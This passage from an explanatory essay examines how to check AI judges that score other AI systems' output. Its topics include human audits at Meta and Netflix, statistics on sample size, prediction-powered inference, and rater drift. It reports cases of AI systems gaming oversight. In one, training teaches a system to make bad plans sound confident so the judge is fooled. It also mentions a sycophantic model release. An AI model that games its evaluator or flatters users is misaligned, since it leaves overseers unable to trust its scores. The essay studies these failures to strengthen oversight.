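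Setting the judge's pass mark two standard deviations below the raters' average allows for samples that people also find hard, but it can make the test too easy. If three raters score 95, 90 and 85 per cent, the average is 90, the standard deviation is 5, and the judge needs 80. If they score 95, 80 and 65, the average is 80, the standard deviation is 15, and the judge needs only 50. When raters disagree that much, developers have more reason to review the guidelines than to trust the judge.

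After an alert, a language model would revise the judge's rubric using the new labels. A person would have to approve the new rubric before use, and the team would keep the old one in case they needed to revert to it. No alert occurred during the five-week trial, so this procedure is untested in live use.

The weekly reading was still useful. Raters noticed, for example, that the system compared stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing. Such problems may not show up in agreement figures, because the raters and the judge follow the same guidelines. When a pattern recurred, Netflix's writing experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

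Kong and colleagues also had raters write a reason for every rejection, to find cases where the judge had rejected a bad explanation for the wrong reason. Revising the rubric using both these cases and the wrong verdicts made the judges better at spotting bad explanations on two of the three criteria. On the third, the original rubric already left little to improve.

Meta uses AI judges to assess AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which the judge and a person label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, the label stands; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The company's best annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. A disagreement may reveal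 a careless rater, an unclear guideline or a faulty judge, and each needs a different remedy.

This procedure can't catch a mistake that the judge and the first person both make. If each misses 20 per cent of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss about 4 per cent. If the person sees the judge's verdict and accepts it, together they will miss the full 20 per cent. The first person therefore has to choose a label without seeing the judge's, especially because people readily over-rely on AI verdicts.

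#### What Meta's first audit found

Luo and Gao measure a judge by its net detection rate, which is the share of real failures it flags minus the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The change a judge reports is the real change multiplied by this rate, so with a rate of 0.55, a 10-point fall in failures would look like a fall of 5.5 points.

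Meta's judges had been in use for more than a year before anyone checked them against independent audits. Each component had looked acceptable on its own, but together the judges had a net detection rate of −0.022, no better than chance, for failures caused by the agent rather than by missing business information. After repeated audits and revisions, the rate reached 0.550, compared with 0.611 for people working with the judges. The guidelines, judges and rater training all changed during this time, so the figures don't show which changes helped.

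Later, the human reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the audit labels. Luo and Gao say this made the reviewers' accuracy impossible to measure, and they do not assume it was perfect. Total agreement could mean that nobody made mistakes, or that one set of labels had influenced the other.

#### Renewing the labels

Reference labels go out of date because the old plans they cover don't contain new kinds of flaw. Meta therefore keeps adding settled cases to the set it uses to test raters, and mixes some of them into the raters' normal work without telling them. It also keeps a separate fixed set for comparing versions of the judge. The three experts' developers would need both a fixed set, to make scores comparable over time, and new plans, to test whether the judge can handle what the system writes now.

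Replacing the language model behind the judge calls for a new check even if the rubric stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can change when only the judge has changed. They compared Qwen3 judges ranging from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and found that only the first increase in size, to 4 billion, gave a robust improvement.

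AI labels can also easily get into the reference set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a code-quality benchmark in which people supplied the reference scores for 15 of 54 directories, and a model calibrated on human scores supplied the other 39. The paper acknowledges that it argues against this arrangement. Someone who didn't know where the scores came from would think the benchmark measured agreement with people, when for most directories it measured agreement with a model.

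### How many plans people need to check

Suppose the experts check *n* randomly chosen plans and agree with the judge about all of them. If the judge were wrong about a share *e* of all plans, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *e* gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, roughly 3/*n*.

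| Random checks, no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single day's reading therefore shows very little, even if the experts find no errors. The three experts would need 30 days to check 300 plans. By then the system would have written 30,000, and an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 300 wrong verdicts. If the judge had gone wrong only in the last week, only 70 of the checks would be recent enough to reveal it. Even if those 70 turned up no errors, they would rule out only error rates above about 4 per cent.

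Rare disasters are even harder to find. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous, 300 random checks have only a 3 per cent chance of including one.

These limits require a random sample. If the experts read only the plans that look most doubtful, they will miss the judge's confident mistakes. Netflix's sample included set shares of explanations that passed immediately, passed after revision or never passed, and it favoured newer titles, where problems were likely to appear first, so it wasn't a simple random sample either. Suppose explanations for new titles make up 10 per cent of all explanations but half of the sample, and the judge is wrong about 6 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. The error rate is then 3.5 per cent in the sample but 1.5 per cent overall. Developers can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all explanations.

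### Correcting many AI scores with a few human ones

Developers can get more out of 300 expert marks by combining them with the judge's marks for all the other plans. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few reliable measurements. To estimate an average, it takes the AI's average and subtracts the AI's typical error:

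$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f(X_j) - Y_j\right)$$

The first sum covers the *N* plans that only the AI judge has marked, where *f* is the judge's mark. The second covers the *n* plans that the experts have also marked, where *Y* is the experts' mark.

Suppose the judge gives an average of 70 points to 30,000 plans. On 300 randomly chosen plans, it gives an average of 69 and the experts give 63. The judge is 6 points too generous, so the corrected average is 64. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends this far on either side:

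$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}$$

Here *σ<sub>f</sub>* is the standard deviation of the judge's marks, and *σ<sub>f−Y</sub>* is the standard deviation of its errors. With so many AI marks, the second fraction is tiny, so the width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary. An error of exactly 6 points on every plan would do no harm, because the correction would remove it.

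To see how much expert time this saves, suppose the standard deviation is 15 for the experts' marks and 14 for the judge's. The experts' 300 marks alone would give a margin of error of 1.7 points.

| Correlation between the judge's and the experts' marks | Margin with the correction | Margin with the tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

With the best AI judge, 300 expert marks give an estimate about as precise as 1,800 would alone, but with the worst, the basic correction makes the estimate less precise than the experts' marks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by giving the AI's marks a weight, which can fall to zero if they are no use. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least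 as precise as the experts' marks alone.

Savings as large as those in the first row are unlikely where developers most need them. Dorner (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, argues that when the systems under test are among the most capable, an AI judge can help no more than doubling the human data would. The savings in Dorner's experiments were smaller still. Even a doubling would be useful, but it would leave the three experts far from able to judge a thousand plans a day.

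#### Why an old correction can mislead

Another correction uses the judge's error rates. If the judge approves a share *q*<sub>1</sub> of good plans, rejects a share *q*<sub>0</sub> of bad ones and approves a share *p̂* of all plans, the estimated share of good plans is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

The denominator is Luo and Gao's net detection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction for the judge's errors and points out that the correction can stay valid when the mix of work changes, provided an assumption about the judge holds. Developers might therefore hope to measure the error rates once and reuse them.

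But those rates can change as the trained system changes. Suppose the judge at first approves 90 per cent of good plans and rejects 60 per cent of bad ones. Training then teaches the system to make bad plans sound confident, so the judge now rejects only 40 per cent of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans, in truth | 60% | 50% |
| Plans the judge approves | 70% | 75% |
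| Estimate using the old error rates | 60% | 70% |

The estimate rises by 10 points while the real share of good plans falls by 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal with real models answering biology questions. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing a correction across models in that subject produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The experts therefore need to mark plans from each new version of the system before developers compare it with the previous one.

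Both methods correct the judge's average score. They can show that this average is 6 points too high without showing which plans the judge overrated. Subtracting 6 from every score wouldn't change the training, so to correct it, developers have to find what the overrated plans have in common and change the summary.

### When the experts change

People don't mark consistently, though all these tests treat the experts' marks as fixed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each person rated seven ideas per round, one of which was repeated without their being told. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, a change small enough to be chance. Individual ratings varied so much more that one person's rating had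 to move by about 4.4 points before it was clear that their opinion had really changed. The relative importance of qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly.

Between rounds, the researchers adjusted an AI judge to match the first ratings and had it choose new AI-written ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea's score rose by 0.44. Once the researchers subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, no improvement remained. The adjustment may still have helped, since nearly half the ideas were the same in both rounds and the results are compatible with a real gain of up to 0.45 points. Without the repeated idea, the researchers could not have distinguished better ideas from drift in the ratings.

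Raters can also become tired or careless. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined records of people who each labelled 200 images and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of a session to the second. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three people labelling text gave longer and longer runs of identical labels, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that one person scored the same chatbot answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

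Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round. Among the ten plans the three experts mark each day, one could be a plan they marked a month earlier. Individual marks are too noisy for one repeat to show much, but if the experts are as consistent as Zhang and colleagues' participants, the average of 30 repeats would reveal a shift of about 0.8 points on the same scale. If the experts' marks for old plans have risen and the judge's haven't, the experts have changed.

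### Who may change the standard

Suppose the repeats show that the experts no longer mark plans down for leaving out costs. They may have concluded that cost estimates made before a pilot study are worthless, or they may have got used to the trained system's plans, which never include costs. Their marks are the same either way, so a judge that developers automatically retrain on the latest marks will stop penalising plans that omit costs, and its agreement with the experts will stay high.

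Someone therefore has to ask the experts why they changed, then decide whether the standard should change too. Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying a goal, which adds information about what people already wanted, from revising it, which sets a new goal. After a revision, any later drift is measured from the new goal. They would leave revision to the "principal", the person or institution with the authority to set the goal, although AI can analyse the options and advise.

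For the research plans, the principal might be the hospital or charity that pays for the research. It should not be the developers alone, who have an interest in dropping a criterion that their system fails. Whoever decides should record the reason and have a fixed set of plans marked under both the old and new standards, so that everyone can see which verdicts change. If the principal rejects the change, the experts' recent marks need correcting, and the judge should go back to the earlier rubric.

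Approval means little if the person giving it lacks the evidence or time to judge the work, or the power to stop it. Li and colleagues cite the term "moral crumple zones" for people in that position, who take the blame for systems they couldn't control. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but the company launched it anyway.

An institution also cannot pass its responsibility to the AI. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument. Li and colleagues leave open whether a principal's standard is legitimate, so a properly authorised rubric could still ignore the patients the research affects.

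### Work that nobody can judge

When the experts check 300 approved plans and find nothing wrong, they have shown that flaws they would notice are rare. How rare other flaws are depends on how often the experts would notice one. If they notice a share *d* of serious flaws, the highest plausible share of approved plans with such a flaw is about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

| Share of serious flaws the experts notice | Highest plausible share of flawed plans after 300 clean checks |
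|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% |

In the last row, every approved plan could have a serious flaw and the experts might still find nothing.

Developers can estimate *d* for ordinary plans by planting flaws in them and counting how many the experts catch, much as Meta tests its reviewers with cases whose answers it knows. But somebody has to understand a flaw to plant it. For plans that rest on science nobody understands, *d* could be as low as zero, and checking more plans wouldn't reveal its value.

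The argument about identical records also applies to the experts' verdicts. If the experts would approve both a sound plan and an unsound one, adding their verdicts to the record doesn't make the two plans any easier to tell apart.

Carrying out a plan can sometimes show whether it is sound, because people can take a laboratory measurement without understanding the theory behind the plan. Developers could test a few plans this way on a small scale and compare the results with the judge's scores. But some results take years, and a drug trial might not reveal a flaw until patients have been harmed.
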